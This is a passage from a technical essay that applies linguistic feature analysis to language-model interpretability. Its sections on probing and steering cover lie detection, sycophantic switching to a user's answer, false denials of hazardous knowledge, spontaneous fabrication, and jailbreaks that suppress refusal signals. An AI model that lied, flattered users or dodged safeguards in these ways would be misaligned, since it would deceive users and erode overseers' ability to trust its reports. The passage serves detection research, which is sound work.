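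For organisms, the directions identified the right group 90% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B and 80% of the time in Qwen3 14B. Steering succeeded 65% of the time in the Llama model but only 12% in the Qwen model. Directions with similar probe accuracy can therefore have very different effects on behaviour.

Steering success also depended on how the directions were found. Sakata and colleagues' method learns to map a thing's activation to that of its group. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions found this way steered successfully 56% of the time, compared with 35% for those from a trained classifier and 16% for those from simple averages. Averages therefore aren't always better for steering, despite the results on true and false statements.

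Successful steering shows only that a direction *can* change the output. A large push may produce activations that no ordinary text would produce, so researchers should also try small pushes and check that the model's other answers stay sensible.

#### Controls

Probing and steering both need comparisons that could expose a false result:

- **Random directions.** Any large enough push may change an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sakata and colleagues replaced their steering vectors with random ones of the same length, and success fell from 56% to 0.14%.
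- **Shuffled labels.** A linear probe can usually separate 64 prompts perfectly under *any* labelling if the activations have 4,096 numbers, so its accuracy on its own training prompts means nothing. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the correct answers in their test, accuracy fell from between 74% and 84% to less than 2%.
- **Matched topics.** If all the deceptive prompts are about money and all the honest ones are about gardening, the mean difference will partly be a direction for money. Each topic should appear equally often in both groups.
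- **Held-out wording.** A direction from sentences such as "My father phoned" should also work in a letter or a joke. Sakata and colleagues held out whole branches, and tested directions from Europe, the Americas and Oceania on places in Asia and Africa.

### Sparse autoencoders

To compute a mean difference, the researcher must already have a semantic feature in mind. A sparse autoencoder instead proposes candidates from unlabelled activations. Its encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of numbers *z*, one for each latent, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activation:

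*z* = max(0, *W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

*x̂* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

A latent *fires* when its number is above zero. Each column of *W*_d is the direction that belongs to one latent, so the rebuilt activation *x̂* is a sum of directions, as in the additive model. In a basic version, training minimizes this loss over a very large number of activations:

*L* = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* Σ *z*ⱼ

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalizes latents for firing, so only a few fire on any piece of text. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink every *z*ⱼ and lengthen the directions to compensate.

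The choice of *λ* affects which distinctions get a latent. Suppose a latent firing at strength 2 would reduce the squared error by 0.5. If *λ* is 0.1, the penalty for firing is 0.2, so firing lowers the total loss. If *λ* is 0.4, the penalty is 0.8, which exceeds the reduction in error, and the distinction goes unrecorded. The set of latents therefore depends partly on the researcher's settings, much as Jakobson's feature tables depended on his wish to use few features.

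Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the passages on which it fires most strongly and the words it makes more likely. To connect latents to a category, they can compare how often each one fires in two groups of prompts. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, use the difference

Δⱼ = (share of refused harmful prompts on which *j* fires) − (share of answered harmless prompts on which *j* fires)

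A latent that fires on 90% of the first group and 10% of the second scores 0.8. Joad and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring latents for each kind of refusal and steered with the average of their directions. For comparison, they also steered with random sets of ten latents.

With so many latents, some can score high by chance. If 16,000 latents each fired at random on half of all prompts, and each group had 32 prompts, the highest score would be about 0.5. Researchers should therefore choose latents using one set of prompts and recalculate their scores on another.

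Even a latent that fires reliably may have no effect on the answer. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two latents in an Anthropic model, taken from a cross-layer transcoder (a relative of the sparse autoencoder). Both fire on "green", and the passages that activate them most strongly are similar. When the researchers asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one latent changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did not change it. Suppressing the second latent did affect colour codes, changing the model's code for green to the code for blue.

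They then collected ten groups of similar-looking latents, each containing one that affected the answer to a particular prompt, and had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the latents. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the top passages. Adding the words each latent promotes and the later latents it connects to improved the score to 0.355. A label based on top passages is therefore a poor guide to what a latent does.

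### Directions for trees

In a tree, the feature that separates birds from fish applies only to animals. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, proposed a way for a model to represent this. The step from a general concept to a more specific one should be at right angles to the general concept:

*v*(animal) · (*v*(bird) − *v*(animal)) = 0

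Moving from "animal" towards "bird" would then leave the strength of "animal" unchanged. Categories at the same level, such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, should form the corners of a simplex, which for four categories is a tetrahedron. Park and colleagues reported both patterns for 957 concepts in Gemma, using the vectors the model uses to compute each token's probability.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes what these patterns mean. Its experiments produced the same geometry for categories of randomly chosen words and for random vectors from an untrained model. "Joy" and "sadness" were also at right angles, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. One reason is that random directions in a space of *n* dimensions are nearly at right angles, with cosines that typically differ from 0 by about 1/√*n*, or 0.02 in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions.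 Another is that Park and colleagues had rescaled the space in a way that pushes vectors towards right angles.

A meaningless hierarchy can pass the orthogonality test. For example, six words whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other can be divided arbitrarily into two groups of three, with each group represented by its average, *p*. For any word *a* in the group, *p* · *a* and *p* · *p* both equal 1/3, so *p* · (*a* − *p*) = 0, as the theory requires. If the other group's average replaces *p*, the cosine between *p* and *a* − *p* becomes −0.5. A comparison with shuffled parents would therefore seem to confirm this hierarchy too.

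*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) gives better evidence for the hierarchy. Nava and Wyart showed that words closer together in a hierarchy occur together more often. From this they predicted that the main lines of variation in word vectors should separate broad groups first, such as plants and animals, and then narrower ones, such as birds and fish. Gemma's vectors matched the prediction much better than shuffled ones did, with or without the rescaling. Vectors built only from co-occurrence also came close to Park and colleagues' right angles. The hierarchy is therefore real, but word statistics are enough to explain it, so it isn't evidence of a special mechanism for handling categories.

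Sakata and colleagues then tested whether hierarchies affect what a model writes. They changed only a place's country, then asked about larger regions. After they moved the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, Llama 3.1 8B also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia. The continent changed in 63% of the edits that should have changed it. When the old and new countries shared a continent, the model kept the correct continent 85% of the time.

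Directions from one domain, such as places, often identified groups in another, such as people, but were much less effective for steering there. A direction for intent to deceive that works in business emails would therefore need a new steering test in conversations between friends.

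## The features of lying, in words and in activations

Of the three concepts, deception is the easiest to start with, because linguists have already built and tested a feature table for the English word "lie". In 1981 Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed that a typical lie has three semantic features:

- **Falsity:** the statement is false.
- **Belief:** the speaker believes that it is false.
- **Intent:** the speaker means to deceive the hearer by making it.

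Seventy-one speakers of American English read eight short stories, one for each combination of features, and answered whether the character had lied, had not lied, or "can't say". They then rated how sure they were that other people would agree. A very sure "lied" scored 7, a very sure "did not lie" scored 1, and "can't say" scored 4.

The table summarizes the stories as adapted for Indonesian respondents in *Indonesians do not believe in lying* (Adha, 2020). The scores are averages for 67 of Coleman and Kay's American respondents, taken from *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie* (Adha, 2023).

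| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man who ate a cake denies it. | + | + | + | 6.96 |
| A girl says she is sick to avoid a test, then finds out that she really is. | − | + | + | 5.16 |
| A guest politely calls a dismal party terrific and doesn't expect his hostess to believe it. | + | + | − | 4.70 |
| A man with tickets to a match calls in sick, and his slight stomach ache turns out to be poisoning. | − | + | − | 4.61 |
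| A boy hides where he is going by saying he will pass a certain shop, which has moved without his knowing. | + | − | + | 3.66 |
| Asked if she has seen her ex-boyfriend, a woman says only that he has been ill. He has, but she saw him last night. | − | − | + | 3.48 |
| A nurse mixes up two patients and names the wrong operation. | + | − | − | 2.97 |
| A player truthfully says that someone else moved his opponent's piece. | − | − | − | 1.06 |

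A simple measure of a feature's importance is the average score of the four stories that have it minus the average of the four that lack it. The difference is 2.57 points for belief, 1.48 for intent and 1.00 for falsity. Coleman and Kay found the same order by comparing pairs of stories. hellog's *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論* (2016), a post on a Japanese blog about the history of English, quotes their conclusion.

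### Graded scores and strict definitions

A feature table normally works as a checklist, where a word applies to a case if and only if the case has all the required values. Dictionaries and philosophers define lying this way, though they disagree about what belongs on the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the *Oxford English Dictionary* requires that the statement be false and that the speaker intend to deceive, while the definition most widely accepted by philosophers requires that the speaker not believe the statement and intend someone else to believe it.

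Neither list fits the scores. By the dictionary's definition, the boy on his way past the shop is lying and the girl who says she is sick is not, but respondents gave her a much higher score than him. By the philosophers' definition, the girl is lying just as much as the man who ate the cake, but her score was 1.8 points lower. If lying required all three features, the last seven stories would all score the same, but their scores range from 1.06 to 5.16.

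Coleman and Kay concluded that the meaning of "lie" is a *prototype*, a typical case that other cases resemble to varying degrees. Their theory predicts that a story with all the features of another, plus at least one more, will get a higher score. All 19 such comparisons among the eight stories came out as predicted, 18 of them significant at the 0.01 level.

This result is weaker evidence against checklists than it looks, because the scores are averages. Suppose that 70% of people call something a lie whenever the speaker believes it is false, and the other 30% require all three features. If everyone is very sure, the man who calls in sick gets an average of 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.2, although each person gives him either a 7 or a 1. A mixture of checklists also can't reverse any of the 19 comparisons, because adding a feature never makes a story fail a checklist it already met. The intermediate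 scores could therefore come from disagreement between people, or from their doubts about what others would say. Each person's scores would be a better test.

Prototype accounts of meaning still need semantic features. Geeraerts (2006), in *Prototype Theory*, calls it a misconception that prototype theorists reject componential analysis altogether. His reason is that describing a meaning always requires breaking it down in some way. Coleman and Kay kept the features and changed the rule for combining them.

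### Why the three features go together

The linguist Eve Sweetser asked why English has a word for this particular bundle of features. Sweetser (1987), in *The definition of lie*, found the answer in people's everyday model of how they exchange information. *A Cultural Theory of Information Exchange* (2010) lists three rules in that model:

1. Try to help. Knowledge is helpful, and misinformation is harmful.
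2. Give knowledge. People treat whatever they believe as knowledge, unless they have a reason not to.
3. Say what you believe.

If everyone's beliefs were true, these rules would make the three features occur together. A false statement could not be an honest mistake, so the speaker would have to disbelieve it. The speaker would also know that the hearer would take it as knowledge, so making the statement would normally mean intending to mislead. "Lie" names the case in which all the rules fail at once. The features separate only when real life departs from these idealized conditions. For example, the nurse has a false belief, and the party guest cannot both help and say what he believes.

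On this account, the features of lying are correlated, unlike those of the Hanunóo pronouns. A person who knows that a statement is false can usually guess the speaker's belief and intent. This correlation makes the features hard to separate in a language model, because ordinary text contains few lies that happen to be true.

### Whether a lie has to be false

Falsity had the smallest effect on the American scores, but its role is still disputed. In 2015 Angelo and John Turri told people about Jacob, who tries to mislead federal agents about where his friend Mary is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, so he says she is at the grocery store. He doesn't know that she is in fact at the store. When people could choose between "tried to lie and actually did lie" and "tried to lie but only thinks he lied", only about 10% said he lied.

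Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann replied in 2016 that these options pushed people to consider whether the statement was true. When they reworded the options, 81% of people said that Jacob had lied. Even when they drew people's attention to the truth of the statement, 58% said that he had lied.

In *Lying, Fast and Slow*, Turri and Turri responded with five experiments on speakers who meant to deceive. The table shows how often people said the speaker had lied.

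| Task | Statement false | Statement true |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as quickly as possible | 90% | 59% |
| Think for at least 30 seconds | 94% | 58% |
| Choose "lied" or "didn't lie" | 95% | 67% |
| Choose "thinks she lied and did" or "thinks she lied but didn't" | 95% | 26% |
| Describe the statement in one word | 58% | 20% |

In the remaining experiment, people who read that a speaker was "lying" strongly inferred that the statement was false. People also took longer to judge true statements (1,498 milliseconds) than false ones (1,292 milliseconds). This delay is better evidence for a prototype than average scores are, because people generally take longer to classify atypical members of a category.

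The one-word task has a flaw, because the last sentence of the story told people that the statement was "true" or "false", and some may have repeated that word. There was still a large difference in the experiment with 30 seconds of thought, where the story didn't include that sentence.

Turri and Turri consider four explanations. Falsity may be typical of lies but not necessary, just as flight is typical of birds although penguins can't fly. It may be necessary, and people may sometimes say "lied" only to acknowledge the speaker's point of view or to blame the speaker. It may be irrelevant, and the wording of the questions may have created the effect. Or people may have more than one concept of lying. Turri and Turri tentatively favour the first explanation but admit that it is hard to distinguish from the last.

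The wording of the options changed people's answers here, as it did in the kinship triads. We therefore can't establish whether falsity belongs in the table by asking a language model a single question about whether someone lied.

### "Lie" in other languages

Researchers have repeated Coleman and Kay's study in several languages. The table gives the difference each feature makes, calculated from the average scores Adha compiled, using the same method as for English.

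| Language | Belief | Intent | Falsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 2.92 | 1.60 | 0.77 |
| Spanish (Madrid) | 2.69 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| English (United States) | 2.57 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| Arabic (Mecca) | 2.50 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Spanish (Ecuador) | 2.21 | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| Russian | 2.07 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
| Indonesian | 0.74 | 1.43 | 3.11 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 0.68 | 1.59 | 2.17 |

Belief matters most in six of the eight groups, and falsity matters most in Indonesian and Mandarin. The ranking below first place is less certain. Adha ranks falsity above intent for Spanish and Russian, but intent is slightly ahead in these averages for all three groups.

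Adha also concludes that Indonesian and Chinese speakers may disregard belief altogether, but the Indonesian scores suggest that belief matters mainly when the statement is false. The speaker's belief adds only about 0.2 points on average when the statement is true, but about 1.25 when it is false. Indonesians seem to look first at whether the statement matches the facts, and then give a false statement a higher score if the speaker knew it was false.

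Other studies have found that falsity is the most important feature of the Japanese word *uso* and of *lot* in Tzeltal, the Maya language of the plant-sorting study. These words may not be exact translations of "lie". Japanese speakers can say *uso* without accusing anyone of doing something bad, and can also use it as an exclamation. Translating the question may therefore impose an English category, as "animal" would in Trukese.

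Coleman and Kay gave the nurse's story a minus for intent, but it mentions that she is anxious to keep her job, and one of Adha's Indonesian respondents thought she was pretending to know the answer. For that reader, the story has a plus for something close to intent, so part of what looks like an effect of falsity comes from the plot. With only one story for each combination of features, nobody can separate the effect of falsity from the effect of the plot.

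### A story test for language models

A version for language models should therefore use several stories for each combination. A researcher could write 12 scenarios with eight versions each, for 96 stories. In one scenario, a landlord tells a prospective tenant, "The boiler works."

- To vary falsity, the boiler is either broken or working.
- To vary belief, the landlord thinks that it is broken or that it is working. He can be wrong either way, for instance because a plumber came that morning.
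- To vary intent, he either wants the tenant to believe something untrue or doesn't. If he thinks the boiler works, he can still mislead the tenant by not mentioning that the gas is off. If he thinks it is broken, he can be reading an old advertisement aloud to a tenant who he knows has seen the leak.

The model rates each story from 1 (certainly not a lie) to 7 (certainly a lie). The following averages are invented.

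| Landlord's state of mind | Statement true | Statement false |
|---|---|---|
| Neither disbelief nor intent | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Intent only | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Disbelief only | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Both | 5.5 | 6.0 |

The researcher then fits a regression in which *F*, *B* and *I* are 1 if the story has falsity, belief or intent and 0 if it doesn't:

score = *w*₀ + *w*₁*F* + *w*₂*B* + *w*₃*I* + *w*₄*FB* + *w*₅*FI* + *w*₆*BI* + *w*₇*FBI* + *s* + error

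The term *s* accounts for scenarios that get high or low ratings in every version. The weights *w*₄ to *w*₇ are interactions, which measure how much the effect of one feature depends on another. The baseline *w*₀ is 1, falsity adds 0.5, belief adds 2, intent adds 1, and belief and intent together add another 1.5, while the other interactions are zero. This model would be close to the philosophers' definition because it gives high ratings only when the speaker both disbelieves the statement and intends to deceive.

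Leaving out the interactions would hide an odd pattern in Coleman and Kay's results. Their story with no features scored 1.06. The average was 3.69 with one feature, 4.51 with two and 6.96 with all three. The second feature added only 0.82 points, compared with 2.63 for the first and 2.45 for the last. Perhaps one or two features make people unsure, so they give ratings near the middle of the scale until the case is clear. The pattern could also be an accident of the eight plots, a possibility the 12 scenarios are meant to rule out.

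To check how precise the estimate of an interaction is, the researcher can estimate it separately for each scenario. If the 12 estimates of *w*₆ average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error is 0.9/√12 ≈ 0.26, so the interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. Asking about the same story a hundred times doesn't reduce this error, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of scenarios.

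Asking a model the same question repeatedly helps with the problem of averages because it shows how the ratings are spread. At a temperature of 1, a model might rate the landlord 4 every time, or 7 half the time and 1 the other half. Both sets of ratings average 4, but only the first looks like a graded judgement.

Three further checks follow from the studies of people:

- In separate conversations, the researcher should ask what the landlord believes and what he wants. If the model sees an intent that the author didn't put there, as with the nurse, the story belongs in a different cell.
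- The answer options should include both "lied" and "thinks he lied but didn't".
- A translation into Indonesian would show whether the model gives falsity more weight for *bohong* than for "lie", or applies one set of weights in every language.

Finally, the researcher should fit the weights on eight scenarios and predict the ratings for the other four.

### Truth and lying in activations

The story test concerns how a model judges other people's statements. Most research on activations instead tests whether a probe can detect that a statement is false or that the model itself is lying. These studies usually report an AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score honest statements higher than lies.

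The broadest comparison comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, consisting of descriptions of behaviour that people generally accept or condemn

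They also built two sets of lies. In the sycophantic set, the model first answered a science question on its own. A user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer then asked the same question, and the researchers counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. In the "expectation-inverted" set, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user now expected falsehoods, they counted the *true* statements as lies.

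In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four and also transferred to some earlier tests of deception, such as a scenario about insider trading. These probes scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so they tended to reverse true and false.

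The probes scored 0.55 on the inverted set, which suggests that they don't detect only literal truth or only what the user expected. A probe that detected only literal truth would put almost all the statements in that set in the wrong order and score near 0, and one that detected only what the user expected would score near 1.

A probe trained on all the sets together did about as well on each as a probe trained on that set alone. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that the activations contain some directions that are more general than others. To find them, they repeatedly trained a probe on all the sets and removed its direction from the activations. The first direction they removed was at least 85% accurate on every set. After removing the shared directions, they found others that worked for one kind of statement and were close to chance on the rest.

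#### Measuring whether two directions agree

Ordinary cosines between the probes' directions gave only a rough idea of which probes would transfer, accounting for 56% of the variation in AUROC. Ying and colleagues obtained 98% with a version that takes account of how activations vary in the test data:

cos_Σ(*a*, *b*) = (*a*ᵀΣ*b*)/√((*a*ᵀΣ*a*)(*b*ᵀΣ*b*))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which gives how much each number in the activations varies and how the numbers vary together. For example, two probes with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the first number has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1 and they vary independently, the adjusted cosine is (9 − 1)/√(10 × 10) = 0.8. The probes give similar outputs because most of the variation is in the first number, which has the same weight in both.

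The adjusted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it isn't surprising that it predicts transfer so well. In a componential analysis, then, two directions at right angles don't necessarily represent separate semantic features.

#### The effect of post-training

Sycophantic lies were closer to other falsehoods in the models' activations before post-training than after. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.62 in the post-trained version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

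Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. A model might contradict its own answer more readily if agreeing with a user no longer resembles saying something false. But the evidence shows only that the two changes occur together, and post-training also changes many other things about a model.

In a steering test on factual questions, all the effects were small, and they mostly changed the model's confidence without changing its answers. Most of the domain-specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers, and the general direction reduced it. The general direction also reflects sycophancy, which has little to do with answering factual questions, so the test may have put that direction at a disadvantage.

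### Lying and negation

A probe can also learn something that only correlates with falsity. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler that linear probes often fail when sentences change from affirmative to negated, because they don't distinguish lying from negation. A small feature table shows one way a probe can go wrong.

| Sentence | True | Affirmative | Mentions the sky's real colour |
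|---|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue. | + | + | + |
| The sky is green. | − | + | − |
| The sky is not green. | + | − | − |
| The sky is not blue. | − | − | + |

In the two affirmative sentences, the "true" column is identical to the last column, which is Burling's problem again. A probe trained only on such sentences might learn that "sky" and "blue" belong together instead of learning a criterion for truth. It would then get both negated sentences wrong.

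Lies are also often denials, as when a man who ate the cake says he didn't. If the lies in a training set contain "no" and "not" more often than the honest answers do, a probe can succeed by detecting negation.

To reduce errors caused by negation, Bürger and colleagues used one direction for truth and another for whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. When Moustafa and colleagues tried a probe of this kind, it helped with some lies and hurt with others, so negation is not the only source of error.

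### Kinds of lie

Coleman and Kay's features describe what makes something a lie, but not what the lie is about or why someone tells it. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), a collection of lies by language models, classifies lies by both. A model may lie about the world, itself or something in the conversation, and it may do so because of an instruction or because of pressure in the situation.

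In July 2026 Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on four of its sets, using Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained the probes on other examples, including fabrications, omissions and exaggerations from the DolusChat data set. The table gives the AUROC at two depths in the model. The last column is for a probe they trained on half of the same set, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the model had been deceptive.

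| What the model lies about | 20% depth | 66% depth | Trained on the same set (66% depth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own nature, such as whether it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender, which it must keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a question about hazardous science | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do a hazardous task | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

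The last column shows that the activations contain information about all four kinds of lie, but the probes trained on other lies didn't find most of it. In the bottom row, those probes scored false denials of knowledge as more honest than honest answers. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that lies told under pressure to avoid harm are mixed up with the model's tendency to refuse. When a model falsely says it doesn't know how to make a weapon, its lie also resembles a refusal.

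The best kind of lie to include in the training data varied with the topic and the depth. At 20% depth, exaggerations worked best for lies about the model's nature, fabrications for lies about hazardous science, and omissions for lies about hazardous tasks. The order changed at 66% depth, but a mixture of all three was never best.

The failure of the mixture is compatible with the results of Ying and colleagues, whose probes did well after training on everything together. They tested the combined probe on the same kinds of statement they had trained it on, whereas Liars' Bench contained kinds that the DolusChat mixture lacked. A probe trained on many kinds of lie can learn what those kinds have in common without learning what they share with a new kind.

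Sparse autoencoders did not solve the problem. In Gemma-2-27B, ordinary linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.50 across the four sets with activations and 0.48 with autoencoder latents. Moustafa and colleagues did not run significance tests, so small differences between their results mean little. The reversal in the bottom row is too large to dismiss on those grounds, and the original Liars' Bench study found the same reversal in a Llama model.

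#### White lies and omissions

*Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear boundaries in activations separate white lies from malicious ones, and lies of omission from lies of commission. It also reports that steering can control each kind of lie, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

A lie of omission, such as the woman's remark about her ex-boyfriend, may contain no false statement, so separating lies of omission from lies of commission is close to separating intent from the other two features. White and malicious lies can both have all three features. They differ in the speaker's motive, which has no column in Coleman and Kay's table but does appear in Sweetser's first rule, to help and do no harm. They also differ in topic and tone, so a boundary between them may reflect those differences rather than motive.

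Huan and colleagues also traced how the model lies when told to, for instance about the capital of Australia. Wrong answers such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared in the middle layers while the model was still processing the formatting between the question and the answer. At those positions, the model drew on the subject of the question around layer 10 and on the words asking for a lie around layers 11 and 12. Blocking either source of information disrupted the lie.

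The intention to lie therefore enters the model's computation separately from the fact it lies about, at least when the prompt states that intention outright. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced its rate of lying to about its rate of ordinary mistakes.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

In much of this research, the model is told to lie because instructed lies are easy to collect and label. In actual use, a model that deceives without being told to is the greater concern. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B. Each prompt gave the model a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest, to make something up or to leave something out. Others contained only an incentive to deceive, and another model judged whether the answer was honest.

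Luikham took directions from the model's response at layer 35. The directions for instructed and spontaneous fabrication had a cosine of 0.52, and those for instructed and spontaneous omission had a cosine of 0.44. Chance would give about 0.01. The directions in each pair therefore partly overlap, but the probes did not transfer equally well both ways.

| Training examples | Test examples | Accuracy |
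|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 100% |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 98% |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 93% |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 89% |

The labels for instructed deception came from the instruction itself, so a probe could get the perfect score by detecting traces of that instruction in the activations, without detecting deception itself. Spontaneous examples contain no such instruction, which may be why probes trained on them transferred better.

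The difference was much larger when the probes had to tell fabrication from omission. Probes trained on instructed examples identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, but recognized almost all the honest answers. Probes trained on spontaneous examples identified all the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions. So a distinction that a model draws clearly when the prompt names it may be hard to find with the same probe when the prompt doesn't.

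The instructed directions, however, worked better for steering. Luikham regenerated answers that had been spontaneous fabrications while steering the model against deception. The instructed direction made 97% of them honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction. Random directions made 35% honest, so part of the effect was not specific to deception. There were few cases because the model rarely fabricated without being instructed to.

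The best directions for steering the model's behaviour came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. But a probe at that position detected spontaneous deception with only 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing. These results come from one model and from scenarios that another model wrote, so they may not apply more widely.

### Comparing the word with the activations

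The divisions in the activations don't match the three columns for "lie", partly because nobody designed these experiments to separate them.

| Feature of "lie" | Closest comparison in activations | What varies along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Falsity | True and false statements of five kinds | Whether the model believes the statement |
| Belief | Answers that contradict the model's earlier answer | Its reason for lying, such as pleasing a user |
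| Intent | Honest and deceptive answers to similar prompts | The instruction or incentive in the prompt |

The activations also differ among statements that all count as lies. If a model believes the opposite of what it says, a sycophantic answer and a false denial of dangerous knowledge are both lies, but the same probe gives them very different scores. Either the model has no single direction for everything English speakers call a lie, or it has one that these probes mostly miss.

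Falsity and belief are especially hard to separate in a model's own statements. A story can specify both separately, for example that the boiler is broken and that the landlord thinks it works. When the model speaks for itself, it has no access to the facts apart from its training and the prompt, so its activations can reflect only that a statement conflicts with what it has learned or read.

A researcher could test this with questions that a model consistently gets wrong. Suppose a small model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and, when told to lie, answers "Canberra". The answer is true, but the model believes it is false and means to deceive. A probe for lying should still detect the lie. If it doesn't, it has probably learned something about the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" from other examples.

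A componential analysis of deception therefore needs two feature tables. The table for stories about other speakers can have separate columns for falsity and belief. The table for the model's own statements needs a belief column but no falsity column. It should also have columns for the reason for lying and the subject of the lie, since these affect whether a probe for one kind of lie detects another.

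## How models separate harm from refusal, and the kinds of each

The features of harm and refusal cross, so there are four combinations of request and response.

| | The model refuses | The model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Asked how to steal money from an old woman, it declines. | Asked for a message that will frighten a former colleague into silence, it writes one. |
| **Harmless request** | Asked how to kill a frozen program on a computer, it declines because of the word "kill". | Asked how to bake a cake, it gives a recipe. |

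If a model refuses all harmful requests and no others, a direction computed from its activations could represent either harm or refusal, just as word use could not distinguish the odd kinship column from sex. To separate the two, a researcher needs the model's mistakes (harmful requests it accepts and harmless ones it refuses), which belong in the top-right and bottom-left cells.

### Where in the prompt each one appears

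In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected requests of all four kinds for Llama and Qwen models. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. The model can draw on the entire request at both positions.

At each position, the researchers located two groups, the harmful requests the model refused and the harmless ones it answered. They then checked which group the model's mistakes were closer to.

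| Mistake | At the end of the request, closer to | At the end of the prompt, closer to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations grouped requests by harmfulness at the end of the request and, a few tokens later, by whether the model was about to refuse. The difference between the two groups' mean activations gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between these directions was only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' slides.

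Steering along either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates could not show whether the directions had different meanings. The researchers needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing call for different words. They described what the user wanted and asked whether it could cause harm, telling the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The slides give these examples:

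| The user wants to make | Without steering | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | Certainly (harmfulness added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (harmfulness subtracted) | No |

The cake example is good evidence that the harmfulness direction is more than a tendency to refuse, because adding that direction made the model answer "Certainly" instead of refusing.

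The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues conclude that steering along it generally leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because the model still answers "No" about the cake. But in the bomb example, the same steering changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which taken literally means that a bomb is harmless. More likely, the direction promotes words of refusal, including "No". If so, it would have produced "No" for the cake whatever the model's judgement.

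A commenter on a LessWrong post about the study, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, raised a related objection. The commenter asked whether the direction really controls refusal, since answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's effect, which is to bring out words that express refusal. They left open whether models represent the idea of declining at all.

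Changing the answer words would make the test clearer. If the question were "Is this request safe?", the correct answer for the cake request would be "Certainly". A refusal direction that only promotes "No" would then make the model call the request unsafe, while one that doesn't change the model's judgement would not. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would also help.

Other results support the view that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. Further training to accept harmful requests also had little effect on the harmfulness signal. A detector built from this signal correctly classified 75% of requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC*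 (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal in models with safety training.

A feature table for how a model treats requests therefore needs separate columns for harm and refusal, even where their values match.

### Eleven sets of refusals

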